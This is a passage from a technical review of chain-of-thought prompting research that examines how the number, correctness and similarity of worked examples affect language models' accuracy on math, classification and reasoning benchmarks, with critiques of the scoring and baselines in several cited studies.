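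The rest of the gain must come from something else. The corrupted 128-example prompt still has 112 more questions with correct answers than the 16-example prompt. These show what kind of geometry to expect and how reference answers are written, for example whether square roots are left as they are. The format could matter if scoring requires an exact match. A prompt with questions and answers but no rationales would have helped separate these possibilities, as would a prompt with no examples.

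It's also unclear whether the drop comes from losing the procedures. An example that pairs a question about one triangle with a solution about another contradicts itself, and 127 such examples might distract a model even if it would have learned nothing from the right solutions. Chung and colleagues say the test controls for prompt length, but that's true only if the first rationale is about as long as the average one.

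The result does rule out the simple account in which Qwen3 learns like the theorem's basic learner, which works out each step from the previous one alone. If the intermediate result is the same text in every example, that learner must give every question the same answer, because it has only that text to work from. Qwen3 got about two thirds of the questions right, so it evidently has another way to get from a question to an answer, whatever it takes from the examples.

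### Invalid rationales in short prompts

Several years earlier, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) had shown that models tolerate bad rationales. It rewrote the standard handwritten examples so that the reasoning made no sense. In one problem, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. In the invalid one, the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 were left. Nothing in the problem or the earlier steps produces the 6, but the final answer is correct.

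"Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting" tested the prompts on 800 GSM8K questions with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The model scored 15.4% when the examples had no reasoning steps, 48.5% when the steps were valid and 39.5% when they were invalid. According to the paper's abstract, invalid reasoning achieves "over 80-90% of the performance", but that figure includes the 15.4% the model scored without any reasoning steps. Invalid steps produced about 73% of the improvement that valid ones did. When the model reached a correct answer after reading invalid steps, its own reasoning was almost always sound, so it hadn't copied them. On 196 questions, only one of the two prompts with reasoning steps led to a correct answer, and on 62 of those it was the invalid one.

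Other changes lowered the score much more. Shuffling both the numbers and the phrases within each rationale reduced it to 23.1%. Replacing them with numbers and phrases unrelated to the question reduced it to 11.0%, below the score with no rationales. Wang, Min and colleagues read 20 of the solutions the model wrote after seeing unrelated rationales and found that 15 were about something other than the question. The model had copied the irrelevance of these examples, although it hadn't copied bad logic from examples that contained it.

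They concluded that the model could already reason about such problems and that the examples mainly showed it what a solution should look like. Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023), in *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, similarly found that steps may convey what the task is more than how to solve it. Critics objected that the evidence came from too few tasks and that those tasks were too easy. In response, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* retested the finding and reported that examples with invalid reasoning improved performance about as much as examples with valid reasoning.

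The corrupted examples in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* resemble the unrelated rationales in this older experiment, since nearly every question comes with a solution to something else, though they keep the correct final answers. The older model did worse with unrelated rationales than with none, whereas Qwen3 lost at most 2.5 points. A likely reason is that Qwen3 reasons at length before it answers, whatever the examples look like. Wang, Min and colleagues had earlier seen a hint of this in Flan-PaLM, a Google model whose training included written rationales for both kinds of task they studied, because none of their changes to the examples affected it much. Cheng and colleagues, who added noise to the examples given to recent strong models, also conclude that such models mostly ignore examples. A model that ignores a bad rationale may ignore a good one too, so its resistance to corruption doesn't show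 that it learns well from examples.

### More examples make systematic errors matter

A handful of examples may be too few to override what a model already does. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on open models from 2024, none of them reasoning models. In GSM8K rationales, they swapped plus with minus and times with divided by, but kept the final answers correct. In problems about dates, they moved every date in the reasoning by 30 days. With four or five examples, these changes made hardly any difference, as in the 2022 experiments. With 40, they halved accuracy on both tasks.

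This is a much larger effect than Qwen3 showed with 128 corrupted examples. The two tests used different models and different kinds of error. Swapping plus and minus is a rule that a model can apply to a new problem, whereas a fixed solution about one triangle contains nothing it can apply to the next. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* is therefore better evidence than the test in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that models can pick up a procedure from many examples, even though the procedure is a bad one.

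The models may just have become less reliable, without learning the altered arithmetic. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell by nearly half when the rationales stayed correct but a random number replaced each final answer. With either kind of error in the examples, the model's confidence in its next word fluctuated more as it wrote.

### Errors in steps and errors in answers

If examples really work as training data, one might ask whether a wrong step does more harm than a wrong answer. Cui, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, studied this in a small mathematical model. Each example has an input $x_i$, a step $z_i$ and an answer $y_i$. The step is the dot product of the input with a hidden list of weights, and the answer is the step plus some random noise. A single linear-attention layer first computes its own step $\hat z$ for the new input $x$ and then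 predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} y_i \left( a\, x_i \cdot x + b\, z_i \hat z \right)$$

where $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ add up to one. An example's answer counts for more if its input and its step match those of the new problem. Because the layer looks at the original input as well as the step, it can partly make up for a mistake in $\hat z$. Cui and colleagues call this coherent reasoning, and they prove that it gives a lower expected error than a model that passes only the latest step along.

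The formula also suggests why errors in steps could be more harmful than errors in answers. A wrong answer $y_i$ enters the sum once and is diluted by the average, while a wrong step $z_i$ enters the sum and also affects $\hat z$, which the layer computes from the steps in the examples. Cui and colleagues prove that random noise in the inputs or steps raises the error more than the same noise in the answers. In their simulation, noise in the answers left the error almost unchanged, while noise in the steps increased it significantly.

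The proof probably overstates the difference, because it treats the error added by noisier answers as negligible compared with $1/D$. In the same paper's formula for clean prompts, noise in the answers already adds error proportional to $1/D$, so further noise should add error of the same order. Whether steps or answers matter more would then depend on how heavily the layer relies on the steps, which $b$ measures.

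The experiments on language models in that paper don't compare the two kinds of error either. They add a wrong solution to each example, label it as wrong, explain the mistake, and then give the correct solution. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's GSM8K score from 81.0% to 83.4%, and it helped in most other combinations of model and task. The explanation seems to matter. On date problems, the score was 82.3% with ordinary examples, 82.0% when the mistake was labelled but not explained, and 85.1% when it was also explained. A labelled mistake is useful information, so we can infer little from these results about mistakes that a prompt presents as correct.

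*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* compares the effects of wrong steps and wrong answers, which depend on the task. With 40 examples, the two did roughly equal damage in arithmetic and date problems. In a task about whether a coin is still heads up, wrong steps made little difference, but swapping "yes" and "no" in the answers led the model to swap them too, because the swap is easy to learn when there are only two possible answers.

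*Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that, in training data, a chain of reasoning that ends in the wrong answer may still contain many correct steps. This may help explain why, in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, examples that a model wrote itself can work better than the dataset's own solutions even when the model's final answers are wrong.

### When the model has to supply the steps

The examples in the parity experiment gave GPT-4o the step it couldn't find by itself. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead tested examples without rationales, where the model writes its own before answering. All their tasks involve finding a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a transformation of a coloured grid, a function on lists of numbers, or a translation into an invented language. Across 16 models and nine datasets, answering directly beat reasoning first by 5.1 percentage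 points on average. On the two datasets where they could vary the number of examples, from 3 to 15, the gap grew as they added more.

The researchers considered several explanations for why models answered less accurately when they reasoned first. One was that the model's own reasoning puts distance between the examples and the answer, which might weaken the examples' influence. To test this, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. They also moved a model's written reasoning to before the examples and asked for a direct answer. This did substantially better than reasoning in the usual place, but still worse than no reasoning. On two of the datasets, reciting irrelevant text did less harm than reasoning, even when the text was longer. Distance therefore explains only part of the loss in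 accuracy, and the content of the reasoning must explain some of it.

To test whether models fail to find the rule or fail to apply it, Zheng and colleagues asked them to state the rule in tasks using list functions and an invented language, and separately gave them the true rule to apply. Models were consistently worse at stating the rule than at applying it. In the invented language, they answered 16.65% of questions correctly after reasoning but both stated and applied the rule correctly only 5.32% of the time, so many right answers followed a wrong explanation.

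Zheng and colleagues suggest that an answer comes from both the written reasoning and a silent kind of pattern recognition like the one behind direct answers. Among the questions that models got right after reasoning, there were cases where the written rule was wrong but a direct answer would have been right. These were 7.5 times as common as the reverse for list functions, and 3.6 times as common for the invented language. On this view, written reasoning hurts because it adds wrong rules and makes the silent process less effective.

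Reasoning models did not clearly avoid the problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, against 26.5% for direct answers from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. The reasoning models used about 12 times as many tokens as the ordinary ones. All these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the scores may be a poor guide to what current models can do.

The finding most relevant to worked examples is that models are worse at discovering a rule than at applying one. A rationale in an example can state the rule, or at least show it at work, so the model doesn't have to guess it. The argument from learnability is therefore most convincing when a task depends on a rule that the model doesn't know and can't easily infer from answers, which makes school geometry a poor place to look for the effect.

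### What happens when a model trains on wrong steps

In a related experiment on training rather than prompting, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, September 2026) trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, on artificial school math problems. A typical problem describes how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs each manatee has, and then asks for a total. A program generates the problems, so it can also check every step of a solution. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the test problems had up to 23. The models differed only in the solutions that accompanied their training problems.

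| Solutions in the training data | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, exactly 15 | Accuracy, 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| From a different problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

Training on solutions from a different problem was slightly worse than training on none, and on long problems it left the model close to the roughly 15% it would score by always answering zero. The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, even though the solutions it wrote belonged to other problems. Partly scrambled solutions still helped. When the first 30% of sentences were scrambled, the model solved 75% of 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model trained without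 solutions.

In training, valid steps mattered little for short problems but a great deal for long ones. In prompting, Wang, Min and colleagues found that invalid rationales reduced performance by about the same amount at every level of difficulty. A model that reads bad examples in a prompt still has everything it learned before, while a model that trains on swapped solutions has no other source from which to learn the task.

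Puduppully and colleagues also checked the solutions from the model trained only on valid ones. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid solution. Just over half of those invalid solutions had no faulty arithmetic or undefined symbols. Their only errors were using the wrong quantity or naming one that wasn't in the problem. The researchers caution that an invalid solution doesn't prove the model did no useful reasoning internally, and that results from such small models may not carry over to large ones.

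## When more worked examples help and when they hurt

If the examples in a prompt act as training data, adding more of them should usually help. Chung and colleagues find that it does in classification, where ordinary instruction-tuned models get steadily better at tasks like sorting bank messages. On mathematics and detective stories, the same models' scores fluctuate and often fall as examples are added. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, also loses accuracy on mathematics, so using a bigger model doesn't solve the problem. Reasoning models do better on mathematics. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 improve consistently with more examples, and the two Qwen3 models improve with few interruptions.

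In the chart that contrasts classification with reasoning, Chung and colleagues normalised the scores by subtracting each curve's average and dividing by its spread. This removes the size of the change, so scores of 80, 80.5, 81 and 81.5 would produce the same line as scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70. The raw scores for two of the reasoning models, with the examples in their original order, are more mixed than the summary suggests.

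| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.67 | 87.96 | 86.30 | 90.93 |
| Number theory | gpt-5.2 | 89.63 | 91.11 | 88.56 | 91.48 |
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.18 | 65.76 | 65.14 | 73.07 |
| Geometry | gpt-5.2 | 75.99 | 74.74 | 75.37 | 75.78 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 75.97 | 74.03 | 70.78 | 72.73 |
| DetectiveQA | gpt-5.2 | 80.52 | 82.47 | 83.77 | 85.71 |

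Scores rise at every step in only one of the six rows. In geometry, Qwen3-14B does not improve from 16 to 64 examples, then gains eight points at 128. On DetectiveQA, it gets five fewer questions right with the longest prompt than with the shortest. gpt-5.2 gets eight more right on DetectiveQA but gains nothing in geometry.

Each of these scores comes from a single order of the examples. Chung and colleagues also drew a new set of examples and averaged over five random orders, which gives steadier estimates. In number theory, Qwen3-14B rose from 86.3% with 16 examples to 91.2% with 128, improving at every step. Qwen3-8B rose from 83.5% to 88.0% with 64 examples, then slipped to 86.9% with 128. The two ordinary models, tested on geometry with up to 90 examples, are better described as unstable than as harmed by more examples. Qwen2.5-14B barely changed, going from 58.4% to 57.4%. Llama 3.1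 8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8%, a bigger gain than either Qwen3 model made in number theory, but its accuracy varied widely from one order to the next.

Prompt length also confounds the comparison between tasks. A geometry example can be about 30 times as long as one from BANKING77, so a model that handles very long prompts badly would do worse on geometry with the same number of examples, whatever they contained. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran BANKING77 with up to 5,390 examples, enough to fill a window of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B, the model Chung and colleagues use to show that reasoning examples scale badly, did well with small and moderate prompts but lost accuracy at the largest size. Since a long enough prompt can hurt this model on classification too, the confound is hard to dismiss. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was still improving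 slightly, from 80.8% with 3,850 examples to 82.3% with 5,390.

### Turning the thinking off

The ordinary and reasoning models differ in many ways besides how they reason, including age and size. Qwen3 allows a better comparison because users can switch off the long thinking it writes before its solution. Chung and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models the same 128 examples with thinking on and off.

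| Model | Thinking | Geometry | Number theory | DetectiveQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | On | 73.07 | 91.30 | 72.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 65.76 | 88.15 | 72.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 67.01 | 84.63 | 69.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 62.63 | 79.81 | 66.88 |

Thinking helps in five of the six comparisons and makes no difference in the sixth. Chung and colleagues infer that a model needs some mechanism, such as thinking tokens or training in reasoning, to use the reasoning in its examples.

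But thinking helps Qwen3 with mathematics anyway. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scores 97.4% with thinking and 87.4% without it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set. Developers normally test finished models like this one without worked examples. The ten-point gap is about twice what Chung and colleagues found with 128 examples, so these results don't suggest that examples make thinking more valuable. To show that thinking is what lets a model benefit from more examples, they would also need scores with thinking off and 16 examples. Their inference would be much stronger if accuracy rose from 16 to 128 examples with thinking on but stayed flat with thinking off.

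A second piece of evidence is that when Qwen3-14B went from 16 to 128 geometry examples, its accuracy rose from 66.18% to 73.07% while its average number of thinking tokens fell by 24%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the procedures from the examples and had less to work out for itself. This is a natural reading, because a model that had learned a method should need less trial and error.

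At least two other things could produce the same pattern. The solutions supplied with MATH are short, and a model that reads 128 of them may write less. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a recent base model, found that longer rationales in the examples generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500, but that examples can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems. The model's developers left the examples out for those problems.

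The higher accuracy may instead have reduced the average thinking length. Models often think longest about problems they fail, so turning failures into successes tends to lower the average. Comparing thinking length only on questions the model answered correctly with both prompts would remove this effect. Counting the thinking tokens when one rationale replaces all the others would also help. If they fell by a quarter there too, the model couldn't be saving effort by reusing the procedures.

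### The missing score with no examples

The tables in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* have no row for zero examples, so a higher score with 128 examples than with 16 could mean that 128 examples are better than none, or that the first 16 lowered the score and the rest only partly restored it. Published scores suggest that these models do very well without examples.

| Model | MATH-500, published score | Geometry, 16 examples | Geometry, longest prompt |
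|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 23.6 | 32.8 (90 examples) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.4 | 58.4 | 57.4 (90 examples) |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 97.4 | 57.6 | 67.0 (128 examples) |

The published scores come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, and the geometry scores in the first two rows are averages over five orders. MATH-500 covers every subject in MATH, so some of the gap might exist because geometry is harder than the other subjects. For Qwen3-8B, we can check how much of the gap this could explain. Geometry makes up 479 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, so MATH-500 should contain about 48. Qwen3-8B's score of 97.4% means it got 13 of the 500 problems wrong. Even if all 13 were geometry problems, it would have got 35 of the 48 right, or 73%. If MATH-500 included only 40 geometry problems, it would still have got 67.5%. Both figures are higher than the 67.0% it got with 128 worked examples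 and the 57.6% it got with 16.

So the difference must come mostly from the scoring, the examples, or some other part of the set-up. Strict scoring could account for a lot of it. A script that compares characters would count 3√2 and √18 as different lengths, and "60" and "60°" as different angles, so it would reject one correct answer in each pair. Chung and colleagues clean up the answers before matching them but don't specify which forms they treat as equal. Number theory answers are usually whole numbers, which have fewer equivalent forms, and scores there are much higher. The results for gpt-5.2 also suggest that scoring is part of the problem. The model is later and stronger than Qwen3-8B, yet it appears to fail a quarter of these school geometry problems however many examples it gets.

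If scoring is the main cause, the extra examples may help by showing how the reference answers are written. This would also explain why much of the benefit remained when Chung and colleagues replaced the rationales but kept the final answers. It doesn't easily explain why Qwen3-14B gained nothing between 16 and 64 examples and then gained eight points at 128, unless the unusual answer forms appeared only in the last 64 examples.

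Examples can also lower a model's score, even when they are correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a test of eleven models in which nine scored lower with correct examples than with none. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 79.1 to 37.3. The effect of adding examples can also reverse as the prompt grows. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) measured five models with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Two examples lowered the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.27, and further examples recovered part of the loss. If testing had started at two examples instead of none, the model would have appeared to benefit from examples.

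### Eight examples against none

Cheng and colleagues made the comparison missing from *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, though with ordinary models and much shorter prompts. They tested the Qwen2.5 family from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the Llama 3 family from 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral-8B. They used the full MATH test set and all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so even the prompts without examples asked for a chain of thought.

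Cheng and colleagues found a scoring fault in GSM8K software that made a format problem look like a reasoning problem. In one case, a model correctly put a walking speed of 6 in the box, but the software took 12, the last number in the output. The eight handwritten examples from Wei and colleagues end with the answer, and models that read them tend to do the same, so few-shot prompts consistently beat zero-shot prompts under the faulty scoring. Once Cheng and colleagues read the number from the box, the zero-shot prompts scored higher.

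They also blanked out parts of the examples while keeping the faulty scoring. Accuracy fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx", fell further when they also replaced the reasoning, and returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level when they also removed the closing phrase "So the answer is". Under this scoring, much of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from the examples helping answers get marked correctly.

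Their first comparison slightly favors zero-shot prompting, because they corrected only the zero-shot scores. They corrected both zero-shot and few-shot scores in the later comparisons, where they used seven methods to choose eight training-set examples for each prompt. Two of the methods were simple baselines, random choice and similarity to the question. The others included picking solutions with many steps, picking a varied set, and balancing relevance against variety. Whichever method they used, recent models generally did no better with the examples than without them, and often did worse.

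Changing the number of examples didn't help much. On GSM8K, choosing four or six examples with long solutions beat zero-shot for two models, but only by about 0.2 percentage points, or three questions. On MATH, nearly every prompt with examples did worse than the prompt without them.

A result in their appendix helps in judging all such comparisons. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the errors were the same. Adding the examples fixed 92 errors and introduced 91 new ones. When that many answers change, chance alone will often move the total by 13 or 14 questions, about one percentage point, so small differences between prompts mean little. If answers on the geometry test changed at the same rate, Qwen3-14B's gain of 33 questions from 16 to 128 examples would be about four standard errors, so it is probably real, whatever its cause.

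#### Better examples and ruined ones

Cheng and colleagues tested whether textbook solutions might be too simple to teach a strong model anything. They had two stronger models write solutions, then used these as examples for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Max wrote ordinary solutions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions in which it reconsiders and checks its own steps, and these were so long that no prompt contained more than four. The new examples generally worked better than the standard eight, so quality made some difference. In a few cases they also beat zero-shot prompting, as when the largest model was given six Qwen2.5-Max solutions before answering MATH questions. But the gains were small, and the models didn't start reflecting on their own work as R1 does.

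They then corrupted the examples by replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In one shuffled example, a long R1 solution about a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle became a jumble of words such as "minutes", "pieces" and "hours". In most settings accuracy hardly changed, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced by "XXX".

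Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore worked examples and rely on the instruction. They support this with attention maps from Qwen2.5-7B, which show little attention from the answer to the examples. These maps are weak evidence because the main one shows a single head in the last layer for one question, and the others average over all the heads in a layer, which could easily hide a few important heads. In the circuit that Gao and Gao traced, fewer than a hundred heads looked up the labels. The 183 changed answers also show that the examples affect what a model writes. A safer conclusion is that they change its answers without improving them on average.

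Nonsense is also easier to ignore than a consistent pattern. Examples full of "XXX" contain no pattern to follow, but the 40 examples with swapped operations in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* halved the accuracy of models from about the same period.

#### Weak and older models

Worked examples still helped some models after Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring. Llama 3.2 1B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, improved significantly, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with no examples. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen-7B benefited from examples despite being several times as large as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training may also matter, since newer models have probably trained on far more written reasoning.

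Because the scoring no longer favoured examples, Cheng and colleagues attribute these gains to reasoning. The examples supply steps that the weak models have trouble producing themselves. The researchers compare the models to human learners, who depend on worked examples as beginners and later rely on what they know.

This is in tension with Chung and colleagues' finding that stronger reasoning models are the ones that benefit from more examples. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Cheng and colleagues tested no reasoning models as readers and used at most eight examples. Eight examples may be too few to teach a capable model anything, while 128 may be enough. But 128 examples might produce worse results than none, too.

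### Examples as a guide to the answer format

If worked examples mainly teach the answer format, a few of them should produce nearly all the benefit. The gain should be large where the model would otherwise write its answer in a form the scoring rejects, and small elsewhere. Upasani and colleagues provide a good test because they ran Llama 3.3 70B on a range of tasks with a baseline and then with 4, 16 and 32 examples.

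| Task | Baseline | 4 examples | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 38.82 | 93.72 | 93.48 | 93.45 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 87.56 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | 47.99 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| FDA (extracting facts from documents) | 39.65 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| SWDE (extracting facts from web pages) | 74.17 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
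| English-German translation (BLEU score) | 34.51 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

The first row is hard to explain any other way, because four questions are too few to teach school science. The model must have already known the answers to more than half the test and lost the marks for some other reason. The GSM8K row is similar, since the score rises seven points with the first four examples and hardly rises after that. Cheng and colleagues traced such a gain on the same benchmark to the scoring. Upasani and colleagues interpret both rows similarly, writing that a little supervision is enough to specify what the task requires.

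On the two extraction tasks, by contrast, scores keep rising slowly up to 32 examples, although most of the gain still comes with the first ones. This may be because each example shows another case of what counts as a correct extract. Upasani and colleagues conclude that long prompts help when the examples contain specific information the model doesn't have.

They also tried worked examples with rationales on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote solutions of at most ten steps, and they kept the 133 that reached the right answer. Llama 3.3 70B improved with up to four of these examples, then levelled off and got worse. The prompt with 32 examples was under 15,000 tokens long, so length alone explains the decline less convincingly here than in geometry. The result agrees with what Chung and colleagues found for the same model, though the test is small.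 If none of the 133 example questions were also used for testing, only 65 were left, and each one changes the score by 1.5 points.

### How to tell format from procedure

To separate the two explanations for geometry, we would need both a scoring method that accepts any mathematically equivalent answer and a few prompts in addition to the usual one with 128 worked examples.

| Prompt | Result if examples teach the format | Result if they teach procedures |
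|---|---|---|
| No examples, but written rules for how to write the answer | About as good as 128 worked examples | Clearly worse |
| 128 questions with answers and no rationales | About as good | Worse |
| 128 worked examples from another subject, with answers written the same way | About as good | Worse |

If long prompts only teach the format, most of their advantage should disappear under equivalence scoring. If an advantage remained and depended on including geometry rationales, that would be good evidence that the model learns procedures from the examples. Using strict scoring as well would show how much of the published gain came from the format.

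The experiment might still find no learning simply because Qwen3 already knows school geometry. A better test would use a procedure the model can't already know. For example, × could mean "multiply and then add one", so that 3 × 4 = 13. The answers would look like those in ordinary arithmetic, so knowing the format wouldn't help. *MatheMagic* (2025) takes a similar approach, testing whether models can infer the rule behind altered mathematics from up to 512 examples. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily until about 32 examples and then levelled off. The smallest Qwen2.5 models barely improved, with one going from 17.4% to 19.4%. Llama 3 8B reached 32.7% and then dropped sharply after 128 examples. So strong reasoning models can learn new rules from a prompt, and they keep improving well past the point where the format should be clear.

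Examples can also improve a model's judgement on a realistic task. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) tested worked examples for predicting Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher risk score than a patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Models averaged 0.563 when they reasoned without examples and 0.648 with them. A change of format alone is unlikely to explain this gain, because ROC-AUC depends only on how the model ranks the patients.

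The examples also changed what the model reasoned about. Qwen3-8B mentioned signs such as delirium or other neurological problems in 80% of cases, up from 13% without examples, and its scores depended less on general risks such as high blood pressure. Fine-tuning on the same rationales had failed, which is one more reason to doubt that reading examples and training on them are the same process.

### Reasoning models with and without examples

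The common advice for DeepSeek-R1 is to leave examples out. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) recommends avoiding few-shot prompts because they degrade performance on complex tasks. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), smaller models trained on R1's output also did worse when retrieved R1 solutions were added to their prompts. However, Chung and colleagues find that R1 improves consistently with more examples.

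The advice doesn't hold for every task. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had R1 sort Amazon reviews into five levels from negative to positive. Its accuracy was 76.77% with no examples and 91.29% with 30. The examples show the dataset's convention for where one level ends and the next begins, which R1 can't work out by reasoning. A geometry problem has no such convention, except in how to write the answer.

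Examples barely changed GPT-5's accuracy at predicting which of two research ideas would turn out better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), adding three examples changed its accuracy from 57.65% to 57.89% at low reasoning effort, from 59.61% to 59.03% at medium effort, and from 61.10% to 60.41% at high effort. These differences are too small to show that examples hurt a model that reasons for longer, and they don't suggest a benefit either. Three examples may be too few, since much smaller models did better after training on thousands of pairs.

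Newer models still benefit from examples in at least some settings, as GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus all did on the graph puzzles in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Those prompts had no rationales and left the models little room to reason, so we can't infer from the results whether these models would learn from 128 worked solutions when they can reason freely.

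The advice to avoid examples with R1 may be compatible with its rising scores in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. The first few examples might lower R1's scores by pulling it away from its own way of reasoning, and adding more might then recover some or all of the loss. A single run with no examples, using the same questions and scoring, would show whether R1 does better with 128 examples than with none.

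## Why the most similar example can be the wrong one

Most of the prompts described so far give every question the same examples. A common alternative is to pick new examples for each question, choosing the ones that resemble it most. A program first turns every solved question into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for the new question $q$, and then computes the cosine similarity between $q$ and each solved question $x$:

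$$s(q, x) = \frac{e(q) \cdot e(x)}{\|e(q)\|\,\|e(x)\|}$$

Here $e(q)$ and $e(x)$ are the embeddings, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program ranks the solved questions by this number and puts the top $k$ in the prompt with their rationales and answers.

Two-number embeddings are enough to show how this works, though real ones are much longer. If the new question is at (3, 4) and three solved questions are at (4, 3), (5, 0) and (−4, 3), the similarities are 24/25 = 0.96, 15/25 = 0.6 and 0. With $k = 2$, the prompt includes the first two. The ranking depends only on the texts. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that it doesn't take into account the target model's existing knowledge, so a weak model and a strong one get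 the same examples.

Retrieval works well for labelling because similar questions usually share a label. A bank customer who writes "my card still hasn't come" probably wants the same thing as one who asks when a new card will arrive, so the model can often copy the label of the nearest example. Retrieval also makes the right label more likely to appear among the examples. If the 77 labels of BANKING77 were equally common, 16 random examples would include the right label only 19% of the time. In mathematics, though, changing one number leaves the question almost identical but usually changes the answer, so the model has to reuse the example's method rather than copy its answer.

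### Similar examples against dissimilar ones

Chung and colleagues tested retrieval by building two prompts for each test question, one from the $k$ most similar training questions and one from the $k$ least similar. They compared both with the original examples, which they had not selected by similarity. They averaged the scores over five models: Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen2.5 models and two Qwen3 models.

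On BANKING77, the most similar examples consistently beat the least similar ones. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, they consistently did worse than the least similar examples, unselected examples, or both. Chung and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged the ordinary and reasoning models separately. All the candidate examples came from the task's own training set, so even the least similar geometry example was still a geometry problem.

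Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't solve reasoning problems by matching patterns. It is evidence against the idea that a model copies from whichever question is worded most like the new one. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a model looks up examples by their method, because these embeddings cover only the questions and might not help find examples with the right method. Similar questions may also repeat the same few methods, so a model could learn less from them than from a mixed set, even if no single example was misleading. Order may have mattered too, since the most similar example came first, farthest from the new question, and models often give more weight to recent examples.

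### Two triangle problems

To show how a similar question can mislead, Chung and colleagues use a problem about a triangle XYZ with a right angle at X and legs XY = 60 and XZ = 80. The altitude from X meets the hypotenuse YZ at W, and the task is to find WZ. The dataset's solution first finds the hypotenuse, √(60² + 80²) = 100. The triangle's area is ½ × 60 × 80 = 2400, and also ½ × 100 × XW, so XW = 48. Then WZ = √(80² − 48²) = 64.

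The retrieved example has three right triangles that meet at a point E, each with an angle of 60° there. The longest side, AE, is 24, and the task is to find CE. In a triangle with angles of 30°, 60° and 90°, the shorter leg is half the hypotenuse, so BE = 12 and CE = 6. Both questions refer to a diagram, describe right triangles and ask for a length, but in a triangle with sides 60, 80 and 100, the shorter leg isn't half the hypotenuse. A model that halved 80 would answer 40 instead of 64.

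The example's method doesn't solve the new question, so Chung and colleagues call the two procedurally incompatible. They report that a model given this example tends to reuse its steps and get the question wrong. They also report that a less similar example with a closer structure helps, though they don't print the model's responses.

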